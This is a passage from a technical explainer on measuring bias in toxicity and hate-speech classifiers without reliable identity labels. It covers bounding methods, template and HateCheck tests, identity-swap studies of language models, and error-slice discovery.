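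Kallus and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of records. The first was a sample of 14,903 American mortgage applications, with the applicant's county, income or both as the proxy for race. All the ranges contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were wide and all included zero. Adding income to county barely helped.

They then added a smoothness assumption: among people with the same loan decision, those with similar incomes have a similar racial mix. With income as the only proxy, this showed that lenders approved white applicants either more often than Black applicants or about equally often, but not how large the difference was. Such an assumption could be reasonable for a graded label like a dialect score, where 0.80 and 0.81 are close, but a yes-or-no word list has no neighbouring values to compare.

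The second test used 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and a model that recommended a high or a low dose. The proxies were genetic variants that predict both a patient's race and the right dose. The range showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the model recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others. After the researchers added each patient's current medications, the range also showed that the model did better for Black patients than for the rest, but they still could not tell whether it did better for white or for Black patients. An auditor of comments is unlikely to find a proxy for the author's identity as strong as these variants, and a surname is much closer in strength to the proxies in the mortgage test.

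### A limit from the label's error rate

Sometimes the auditor knows the labeller's total number of mistakes but not how many fall on harmless comments. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) gives a formula for the largest possible gap in that situation, which assumes that all the mistakes fall on harmless comments. With the 2,900 mistakes of case A, the formula gives 33.8 points, the same as the upper limit from counting. If the labeller had also missed 200 mentions and wrongly tagged 180 comments among the site's toxic comments, it would give 37.9 points. The formula limits the size of the gap but not its direction.

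The formula requires that, in both the tagged and untagged sets, the share of comments the classifier flags and the share it passes are each at least as large as the share with a wrong identity label. The auditor can check this, which Bharti and colleagues rightly count as an advantage over assumptions that nobody can test. Case A fails the check because 32% of the tagged comments have the wrong label, but the classifier flagged only 15.2% of the tagged comments.

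This condition will often fail for comments, because classifiers flag few harmless ones and labels for small groups are imprecise. With Californian health-insurance records, Bharti and colleagues' model made too few false positives for them to use the formula for the false-positive gap. When the condition fails, the auditor can go back to counting, which does not require it.

The formula gives much tighter limits for large groups. In a test on chest X-rays, a model guessed the patient's sex from the image and was wrong 2.3% of the time. The researchers could guarantee that a second model, which looked for abnormalities, detected them at rates that differed by at most 10 percentage points between men and women. After they adjusted the second model, that limit fell to 6 points. The labeller in case A has a similar error rate, 2.9%, but that amounts to 2,900 mistakes, which is a lot for a group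 with 5,000 comments.

A measured gap of zero isn't always the best target for a site that adjusts its classifier in this way. Bharti and colleagues proved that when the labeller misses more of one group than of the other, the lowest worst-case limit requires unequal measured rates. In one of their simulations, equalising the measured rates raised the limit on the false-positive gap. A lower limit also doesn't prove that the true gap has shrunk.

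### Assuming which way the mistakes lean

Some sites send comments to moderators in order of toxicity score, so an auditor may want to know whether a group's comments rank too high. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) proved in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* that a proxy label alone can't answer this. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the labeller tags exactly the comments scoring 1 or more as the group's. The same scores and tags could arise if identity had nothing to do with the score, making the ranking perfectly fair, or if the tagged comments really were the group's and no others were, so that every one of them ranked above everybody else's.

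Ghazimatin and colleagues then showed that either of two assumptions makes the measurement possible. The first is that label errors are random, which raises the measured gap in case A from 10 points to 15.0. The second, which Chen and colleagues' probability weights also rely on, is that true identity makes no difference to the score once the label is known, so the classifier treats correctly and wrongly tagged comments alike. This assumption lowers the gap to 7.8 points. An auditor who picks the wrong assumption therefore moves further from the truth.

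The first assumption is doubtful when the labeller and the classifier use the same words. The second might hold for a crude classifier that treats "gay" the same way wherever it appears, but not for one that can distinguish the name "Gay" from the identity term.

Ghazimatin and colleagues found that both corrections usually helped on real data, but they had chosen or constructed the data to suit the corrections' assumptions. For the first correction, they guessed authors' gender and footballers' nationality from names, and ranked the authors by number of fans and the footballers by market value. For the second, they fed the guessed label into the model that produced the scores. They also tested whether the assumptions held, but noted that this may be impossible in practice because it requires data with the true identity, the guessed label and the score together.

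Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use the two corrected figures as the ends of a range. Whether the true gap lies between them depends on the signs of two covariances, which amount to two questions:

- Among comments with the same label, does the classifier flag real mentions more often than other comments?
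- Among comments with the same true identity, does the classifier flag tagged comments more often than untagged ones?

If both answers are yes on average, the first figure (from the weights) is too low and the second (from dividing by the shrinkage factor) is too high. If both answers are no, the first is too high and the second is too low. The table shows the method's results for the three classifiers in the invented example, all of which have a true gap of 15 points.

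| | No assumption | Assuming both answers are yes |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | −6.1 to 33.8 points | 7.8 to 15.0 points |
| Case B | −6.1 to 41.2 points | 12.7 to 24.4 points |
| Case C | −6.1 to 25.4 points | 2.2 to 4.2 points |

The assumption is wrong in case C. The classifier flags 60% of the mentions that the labeller missed and 10% of those it found, so the answer to the second question is no, and the true gap is far outside the range. For comments, the answer plausibly depends on the group, since obvious identity words tend to produce case B and reclaimed slurs tend to produce case C.

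Apart from sampling error, the method also can't produce a range that includes zero, because both ends are the measured gap multiplied by a positive number and so have the same sign. An auditor who accepts the assumption therefore also accepts that the measured gap has the right sign.

Elzayn and colleagues tested their method on predictions of who voted in six American states, with race guessed from names and addresses. They checked the signs, rather than assuming them, using the true race of 1,500 of the 150,000 voters in each sample. Their ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method, and up to 5.5 times narrower. Both methods' ranges contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, but those from the older method consistently ran from −50 to +50 points. On a smaller set of criminal records, the new ranges were 1.7 times narrower on average.

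Those 1,500 voters are a checked sample. In case C, 1,500 random harmless comments would include about 15 missed mentions, nine of them flagged, and about 60 tagged mentions, six of them flagged. That is enough to show that the assumed sign is wrong. But an auditor with 1,500 checked comments, drawn from the four piles, can estimate the gap directly without assuming anything about signs. Without checked comments, the auditor has to guess the signs.

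### Several groups at once

An audit often covers dozens of groups, some of them overlapping, such as Black women or gay Muslims. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) sets a single limit on the calibration gap for all of them. For a toxicity classifier, calibration would mean that within every group, about 70% of the comments scored 0.7 are toxic. The method requires only the error rate of each group's label, so it avoids doubtful assumptions about the pattern of the label's mistakes.

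Each group's total is the calibration error measured with the proxy label plus the smaller of two numbers, the label's error rate or the square root of the product of that rate and the model's average squared error. The limit is the largest total across all the groups.

| Task | Limit at first | After adjusting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income over $50,000 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predicting public health insurance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
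| Finding fluid around the lungs in X-rays | 0.42 | 0.13 |

For small groups, the limits are less useful than they look. The measure averages over all comments and counts those outside the group as zero, so a group with 5% of the comments can't score worse than 0.05, however badly the classifier treats it. Suppose the invented site has 110,000 comments, of which 6,000 mention the group, and the labeller is wrong about 3,280. The label's error rate can then add as much as 0.03 to the limit. Averaged over only the group's 6,000 comments, that allows an error of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also puts no limit on false-positive gaps, since a classifier can be well calibrated for two groups and still flag one group's harmless comments more often.

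The same proxy can be much more informative about some groups than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) used facts such as occupation and family relationship to predict which of four racial categories each of 30,162 people in American census data belonged to. The predictions had about 30 times as much usable variation for one combination of racial differences in income as for another. For the best-measured combination, the estimate was 3.4 points with a standard error of 1.7, compared with 2.8 points using the true labels. An auditor should therefore calculate a separate range for each group.

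### Reporting a range that includes zero

A range from −6.1 to 33.8 points is consistent with a fair classifier, a very harsh one or a slightly lenient one, so it doesn't show that the classifier is fair. Kallus and colleagues argue that even a wide range is informative, as a warning against drawing conclusions from weak data. Xin and colleagues mention such ranges as a possible alternative to relying on guessed race.

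The width of the range matters more than whether it includes zero. If a site tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, a range from −2 to 3 shows that the gap is acceptable, but with a range from 1 to 34 the gap could be within the limit or far above it.

An auditor can also work out what would have to be true for the gap to be zero. In case A, a zero gap would mean that the classifier flagged only about 288 of the group's 5,000 comments, so at least 607 of the 895 flagged comments in the tagged set would have to be wrongly tagged. The classifier would then have flagged at least 32% of the wrongly tagged comments and at most 7% of the correctly tagged ones. If the labeller is a word list that tags "black", the classifier would have to flag harmless remarks about black coffee more than four times as often as harmless remarks about Black people.

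Few readers would believe that, so the auditor can assume that the classifier flags wrongly tagged comments no more often than correctly tagged ones. This raises the lower limit from −6.1 to 6.7 points in case A, to 11.7 in case B and to 1.0 in case C. The upper limits don't change, so all three ranges still contain the true gap of 15 points, even in case C, where the assumption about signs failed. The new assumption is weaker than the one about signs and leaves a wider range, but it can still be wrong. For example, a word list that contains slurs may tag harmless swearing that has nothing to do with the group, and classifiers often flag swearing.

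A report should first give the range without assumptions, then each narrower range with the assumption behind it, stated clearly enough for a moderator to dispute. To account for sampling error, the auditor should move each end of a range outwards by its margin of error. In the mortgage study that margin was small compared with the range, and the same is likely for a site with 100,000 comments. The report should also give the source of the label's precision and recall, since the limits depend on the accuracy of those figures.

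Ranges are a poor basis for choosing between classifiers. The three classifiers in the invented example are equally unfair, but even with the assumption about wrong tags, their ranges are 6.7 to 33.8, 11.7 to 41.2 and 1.0 to 25.4 points. The third classifier looks best because its range is lowest, though the ranges overlap so much that any of the three could have the smallest gap.

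## Testing without identity labels

An auditor can avoid labelling real comments by identity in two ways. One is to write the test comments, so that the auditor knows which group each one mentions. The other is to use software to find sets of real comments that the toxicity classifier handles badly, without naming any group in advance, and then work out whom those comments are about. Written tests can show that an identity word changes the classifier's decision, and searches can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but neither method measures the false-positive gap on a real site.

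### Filling in the blank

A template is a sentence with a blank where an identity term goes. Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "___ people are gross and universally terrible". They filled the blanks with 51 identity terms, including "queer", "deaf", "Canadian" and "middle aged". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with about 1,500 sentences for each term.

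A template test inserts every identity term into the same set of toxic and harmless sentences. Each sentence's group is therefore known, so labeling errors don't shrink the measured gaps as they do when a word list assigns the groups. The gaps also can't come from one group's comments being ruder, since the sentences are otherwise identical.

Dixon and colleagues added up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the rate for all the sentences together. Adding the harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data lowered this total by 29%, while adding the randomly chosen ones raised it by 5%. The AUC over all the templates rose only from 0.952 to 0.960, so an auditor who looked only at overall performance would have missed most of the change.

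Other researchers have applied the method to other languages. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) turns 34 Dutch templates, half of them toxic, into 2,890 sentences and measures how much a classifier's score shifts when only the identity term changes. The ordinary classifier's scores showed more bias on the harmless templates than on the toxic ones.

### Templates against real comments

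Borkan and colleagues tested the early and corrected versions of Perspective on the template sentences and the human-labelled comments in Civil Comments. For the templates, the table shows BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless sentences about a group get higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences about others. It also shows how often a harmless sentence with the identity term scored higher than a harmless sentence without it, which would be 50% for an unbiased classifier.

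| Term | BPSN AUC, earlier version | BPSN AUC, later version | Outscored other harmless sentences, earlier | Outscored other harmless sentences, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

Jigsaw had fixed most of the problem as measured by BPSN AUC, but the last two columns are less encouraging. The later version seldom rated a harmless sentence about homosexual people above a toxic one about somebody else, but it still rated it above nearly every other harmless sentence. A site with a low threshold could therefore keep flagging harmless sentences about homosexual people while flagging few other harmless sentences.

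On real comments, both versions showed more bias than on the templates, and the groups differed more from one another. The later version did better for most groups on comments of fewer than 100 characters. Over comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

Jigsaw had added most of its harmless examples among short texts, because the training data was most imbalanced there. Templates are also short, so template tests covered the kind of text for which Jigsaw had just improved the training data. Longer comments had also shown less bias to begin with, which left less to improve. The classifier did not improve, even on short comments, for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as Black and Asian people.

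The templates broadly identified the right groups, since the terms with the worst template scores belonged to the groups with the worst scores on real comments. But they showed almost no bias against Black people, with BPSN AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00, even though real comments about Black people were among those that both versions of the classifier skewed most towards toxicity. A six-word sentence can't reveal a bias that appears only in longer arguments about race. Some of the extra bias in the real comments may also come from wrong labels, since raters supplied both the identity labels and the toxicity labels.

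### HateCheck

A template set is limited by the range of its sentences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to cover the ways hate-speech detectors fail. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and drew up a list of 59 abilities that a detector might need. They kept 29 for which they could write clear-cut sentences. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful.

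Eighteen of the 29 tests consist of hateful sentences. The other 11 consist of harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, usually with one small change, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates, which the researchers filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

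Dixon and colleagues had not checked whether readers agreed with their labels. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators judge each of their 3,901 sentences. The annotators' agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then dropped the 22 sentences on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other sentences built from the same templates, which left 3,728.

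They tested four detectors. Two were versions of BERT that they had trained on different sets of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, SiftNinja and the part of Perspective that scores attacks on identity. The table shows how often three of the four detectors were right.

| Test | Example | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants" | 89% | 91% | 99% |
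| Neutral statement | "I live with two Muslims" | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| Praise | "I love immigrants" | 22% | 53% | 54% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | "Statements like '… are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Swearing at nobody | "I wish someone could get me the f\*ck out of here" | 99% | 100% | 98% |

SiftNinja was right about every neutral statement, but only because it called nearly everything harmless. It caught 9% of the hateful sentences.

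The first BERT was right on 35% of the sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of the same sentences when they were about any other group. The second BERT was least accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The two models have the same design, so the difference presumably comes from their training data. Perspective was right on 80% to 81% of the sentences about each of the seven groups.

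An auditor who looked only for differences between the groups would therefore have passed Perspective, although it wrongly flagged almost half of the sentences that praise a group. All seven groups are frequent targets of abuse, and HateCheck doesn't put any ordinary group into the same sentences for comparison. To measure something like a false-positive gap, an auditor should also put "dentists" or "neighbours" into the blanks. Some tests count "You make me sick" as harmless because it attacks no protected group. The auditor should drop these tests, because a toxicity classifier is right to flag that sentence even if a hate-speech detector is not.

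### Current language models on the same sentences

The most recent identity-swap study of language models, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), uses the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. Four language models judged every version in September 2026. To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers calculated an excess error:

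excess error for a group = average over templates of (error on that group − average error on the other six)

If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the same sentence about the other six groups, that template contributes 1. If it also misses the sentence for two of the other groups, the template contributes 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. If it misses the sentence for all seven groups, the template contributes 0, because the sentence was hard for reasons unrelated to the group.

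Two of the four models, Hy4 and DeepSeek, missed far more hate against women than against others, despite their high overall accuracy. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2) and 4.4 points for DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6). It was 1.6 points for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Hy4 also missed 2.9 points more hate against immigrants.

The models had to give a reason for each verdict, and the reasons help to explain the gap. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught the same sentence about other groups. In 22 of these, it attributed the sentence about women to personal dislike or denied that the sentence targeted a group, but cited protected status when the template named another group.

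Some of those verdicts are defensible. "I really can't stand women like you" could be a complaint about one person, because "woman" is an everyday word for an adult. The same sentence about "trans people" singles out the identity. Swapping the term can therefore change a sentence's meaning, as replacing "gay marriage" with "straight marriage" in a comment would. But Hy4 also passed "Women are just so sickening", which is clearly about women in general, so differences in meaning can't explain the whole gap.

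The researchers added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the models' instructions. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An auditor who tries to close the gap for one group can therefore widen it for another.

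The false-positive differences mostly disappeared on the shared templates. Across all the harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8) and came from at most five sentences.

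The researchers conclude that these differences came from the make-up of the test and not from the identity term. That is correct, but on a real site Black users may well use reclaimed slurs more than other users do, and GLM would then remove more of their harmless posts. Holding the sentence fixed removes every difference in how groups write, and those differences may cause the harm.

### What a swap can't show

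If a swap changes only the identity term in a sentence, and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, then any change in the decision was caused by the identity term. Even a large set of labelled real comments can't show this as directly, because comments about different groups also differ in topic, length and tone.

How often the effect harms anyone depends on what people write. In HateCheck, Perspective wrongly flagged 16% of the neutral statements and 84% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Suppose a classifier has exactly those rates for every religion, so that swapping one religion for another never changes its decision. Suppose also that on one site, 40% of the harmless comments about Muslims quote abuse to condemn it, compared with 5% of those about Christians, and the rest are neutral. The classifier would flag 43% of the harmless comments about Muslims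 and 19% of those about Christians, a false-positive gap of 24 points that a swap test would not detect.

The opposite can happen too. A swap may reveal a large effect in a type of sentence that hardly anybody on the site writes.

Hateful text also makes up a much larger share of a test than of real traffic. *NaijaHate* (2024) found hate in 0.16% of Nigerian tweets, compared with 31% of the posts in English hate-speech datasets. In HateCheck, the share is 69%. *HateDay* (2024), which samples one day of Twitter, found that academic datasets and functional tests such as HateCheck greatly overestimate how well detectors work on randomly chosen posts.

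Because hate speech is rare, a small false positive rate has large consequences. Among a million Nigerian tweets, about 1,600 would be hateful. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would remove almost 10,000 harmless tweets, and raising that rate to 2% for one group would double the number of harmless tweets that group loses. HateCheck's 96 harmless templates per group are too few to detect this difference, because each one accounts for about one percentage point of the error rate.

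The measured bias also depends on how the templates are worded. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) made slight changes to templates for four language tasks, keeping the meaning the same. The measured bias varied widely and sometimes changed direction.

Another weakness of published templates is that developers can train on them. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested for this by asking two models to rate places, for instance on how intelligent their residents are. Neither model was less biased under the original wording than under four rewordings, so there was no sign that their developers had tuned them to the published test. But the rewording changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one setting, reversing the rating scale raised its refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61%. An auditor should write several versions of each template, report the range of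 results, and count refusals separately from verdicts.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. In any language, swapping identity terms measures how the classifier reacts to a mention of a group, not how it treats the group's members when they write about other things.

### Comments unlike the rest

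Auditors who write tests have to decide in advance which groups and which kinds of sentence to try. Software can instead start from the comments themselves. *Centering the Margins* (2023) uses outlier detection, on the theory, borrowed from disability studies, that people far from the norm fare worse. The procedure for finding unusual texts has four steps:

1. Convert each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar words and topics get similar lists. The comment then has a position, like a point on a map with many dimensions.
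2. For each comment, measure how closely its nearest neighbours surround it, and compare this with how closely neighbours surround those neighbours. A comment that sits in a much emptier area than its neighbours do is an outlier.
3. Mark the 5% of comments that stand out most.
4. Compare the classifier's error on the outliers with its error on all the other comments.

The researchers took 20,589 comments from the part of Civil Comments that raters had checked for identity. About 1,000 of these were outliers. They tested Perspective and two open hate-speech models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, and measured error as the average squared difference between a model's score and the raters' label. The table shows how much higher the error was on the outliers.

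| Model and score | Unusual texts | Unusual identity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, severe toxicity | +68.4% | +59.1% |
| Perspective, identity attack | +37.2% | +70.4% |
| Perspective, toxicity | +5.0% | +35.6% |
| ELECTRA | +22.9% | +14.0% |
| RoBERTa | +35.2% | −2.1% |

Only the middle column shows a search without identity labels. The last column comes from a search for outliers among the 24 identity labels that raters gave the comments, which picked out comments that mention a rare group or an unusual combination of groups. These "demographic outliers" mentioned 3.7 identities on average, against 1.5 for other comments. This method is useful for finding combinations that nobody thought to check, but it requires existing identity labels.

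Perspective's largest increase in error on outliers, 68.4%, was for severe toxicity, where its error was very small on both groups. The average squared error was 0.002 on ordinary comments and 0.003 on outliers. For ordinary toxicity, the score that most sites would use, the error was only 5% higher on outliers.

A higher error also doesn't mean that the classifier is too harsh, because squaring the differences treats a harmless comment with a high score like a toxic comment with a low one. The unusual texts were about 25% more toxic than the rest, and a classifier that recognises plainly harmless comments well will make larger errors on any set with fewer of them. An auditor interested in false positives should compare only the non-toxic comments and count how many are flagged.

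The unusual texts had little to do with identity. They mentioned 1.75 identities on average, against 1.63 for the other comments, and eight of the 24 identities never appeared among them. A comment can be unusual for other reasons, such as being about fishing quotas or being typed in capitals. The researchers suggest that outlier detection could reduce the need to infer people's demographics, but they rightly add that it needs more testing first.

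### Clusters of mistakes

Error-slice discovery looks directly for the classifier's mistakes and tries to find a set that have something in common. Such a set is called a slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, describe a method that works on images and text. For comments, it goes as follows:

1. Run the toxicity classifier on comments that have toxicity labels, and record how wrong each score is.
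2. Use a language model to give each comment a position, as in outlier detection.
3. Link each comment to its ten nearest neighbours.
4. Choose a small set, such as 1% of the comments, that makes the following total as large as possible: the errors in the set + a weight × the number of links inside the set.
5. Train a small model to recognise comments like those in the set, and use it to pick out similar comments from new data.
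6. Read those comments and describe what they share.

The weight in step 4 sets how much similarity counts. With a weight of zero, the software collects the worst mistakes, which may have nothing in common. In a test on photographs of celebrities, raising the weight from zero to 2 nearly tripled the similarity score and produced a slice of blond men. The model being tested, which was trained to recognise blond hair, often misclassified these men because most blond people in its training data were women.

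Yu and colleagues applied the method to Civil Comments, searching toxic and harmless comments separately and without identity labels. Their classifier correctly identified 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice. It wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless comments overall and 39.2% of those in the slice.

To characterise the toxic slice, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the toxic comments as a whole, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT described the slice as detailed discussions that criticise conservatism and defend marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minorities. They concluded that the classifier tends to let through toxic comments with this attitude.

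That description covers the comments the classifier should have caught. Someone auditing false positives needs to know what the comments in the harmless slice have in common, since a 30-point difference could reflect an identity group, a topic such as crime reports, or a habit such as swearing.

### Whose mistakes are they?

These searches need no identity labels, but they depend entirely on toxicity labels, because they count any disagreement between the classifier and the label as a mistake. If the label is wrong, they count a correct prediction as a mistake.

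Raters may have wrongly called some comments in the toxic slice of Civil Comments toxic. One comment mentions "Transgender people who just want to exist and live", and another says the US Catholic Church has only just learned that racism is widespread. The published extracts are short, and the full comments may well be rude, but Yu and colleagues say only that some of the comments are offensive. If the raters were wrong about a comment, the classifier was right to label it non-toxic.

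In the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used for their main comparison, finding a cluster of mislabeled examples counts as a success. Of its 886 image-recognition problems, 248 have deliberately corrupted labels in one category. The software did well on those, with 61% of its top ten images coming from the corrupted category. This is useful to someone cleaning a dataset, but an auditor could easily mistake a cluster of bad labels for a biased classifier.

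Biased raters can also keep the software from detecting the classifier's mistakes, just as they can hide a false-positive gap. If the raters and the classifier both label harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the software counts the classifier's predictions as correct.

Readers can also misjudge what the examples in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing 15 computer-science students sets of 20 photographs on which an object-recognition model had done badly. Two slice-discovery tools had chosen some of the sets, and the others were random samples of the model's mistakes. The students described the kind of image they thought the model got wrong. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and checked whether the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual.

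| Source of the images | Descriptions that proved correct |
|---|---|
| Domino, a slice-discovery tool | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice-discovery tool | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than looking at random mistakes. The researchers could test 136 of the 180 descriptions, because they didn't find enough matching images for the others.

Students were no more likely to describe a slice correctly when it seemed to have a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two tools. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

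Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools mislead people because they select the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments on every subject. If a site has 2,000 harmless comments about Ramadan, the classifier will flag about 100 of them. A tool may group 60 of those with 20 that the classifier passed, which makes a slice with an error rate of 75%. People who see that slice will probably think the classifier is biased against Muslims, although it flags harmless comments about Ramadan at the same 5% rate as any others.

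To find out, the auditor has to draw a fresh sample of harmless comments about Ramadan, including ones the classifier passed, and compare the classifier's flag rate on this sample with its rate on the background. Finding comments about Ramadan again requires identity labels. Johnson and colleagues ranked images by their similarity to each description and checked the best matches by hand. Doing the same with comments would favour those that use the most obvious words, as Jigsaw's preselection did.

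The search does reduce the labelling needed, because the auditor knows which group to look for and which comments to read. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which software proposes mistakes that seem to belong to the same group, or slice, and a person confirms or rejects them. In tests on toxicity classification, selecting the cases with the most uncertain predictions for review came close to the best accuracy for several slices with 2% to 10% of the slice membership labels. The researchers had defined those slices in advance, so the tests don't show how well the method works when nobody knows what the mistakes have in common.

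Reading comments can't always show which group wrote them. If a slice consists of friendly comments full of slang, the readers may suspect that most of the writers are Black, but only the writers can confirm it. The auditor has to ask a sample of them before reporting that the classifier treats Black users worse.
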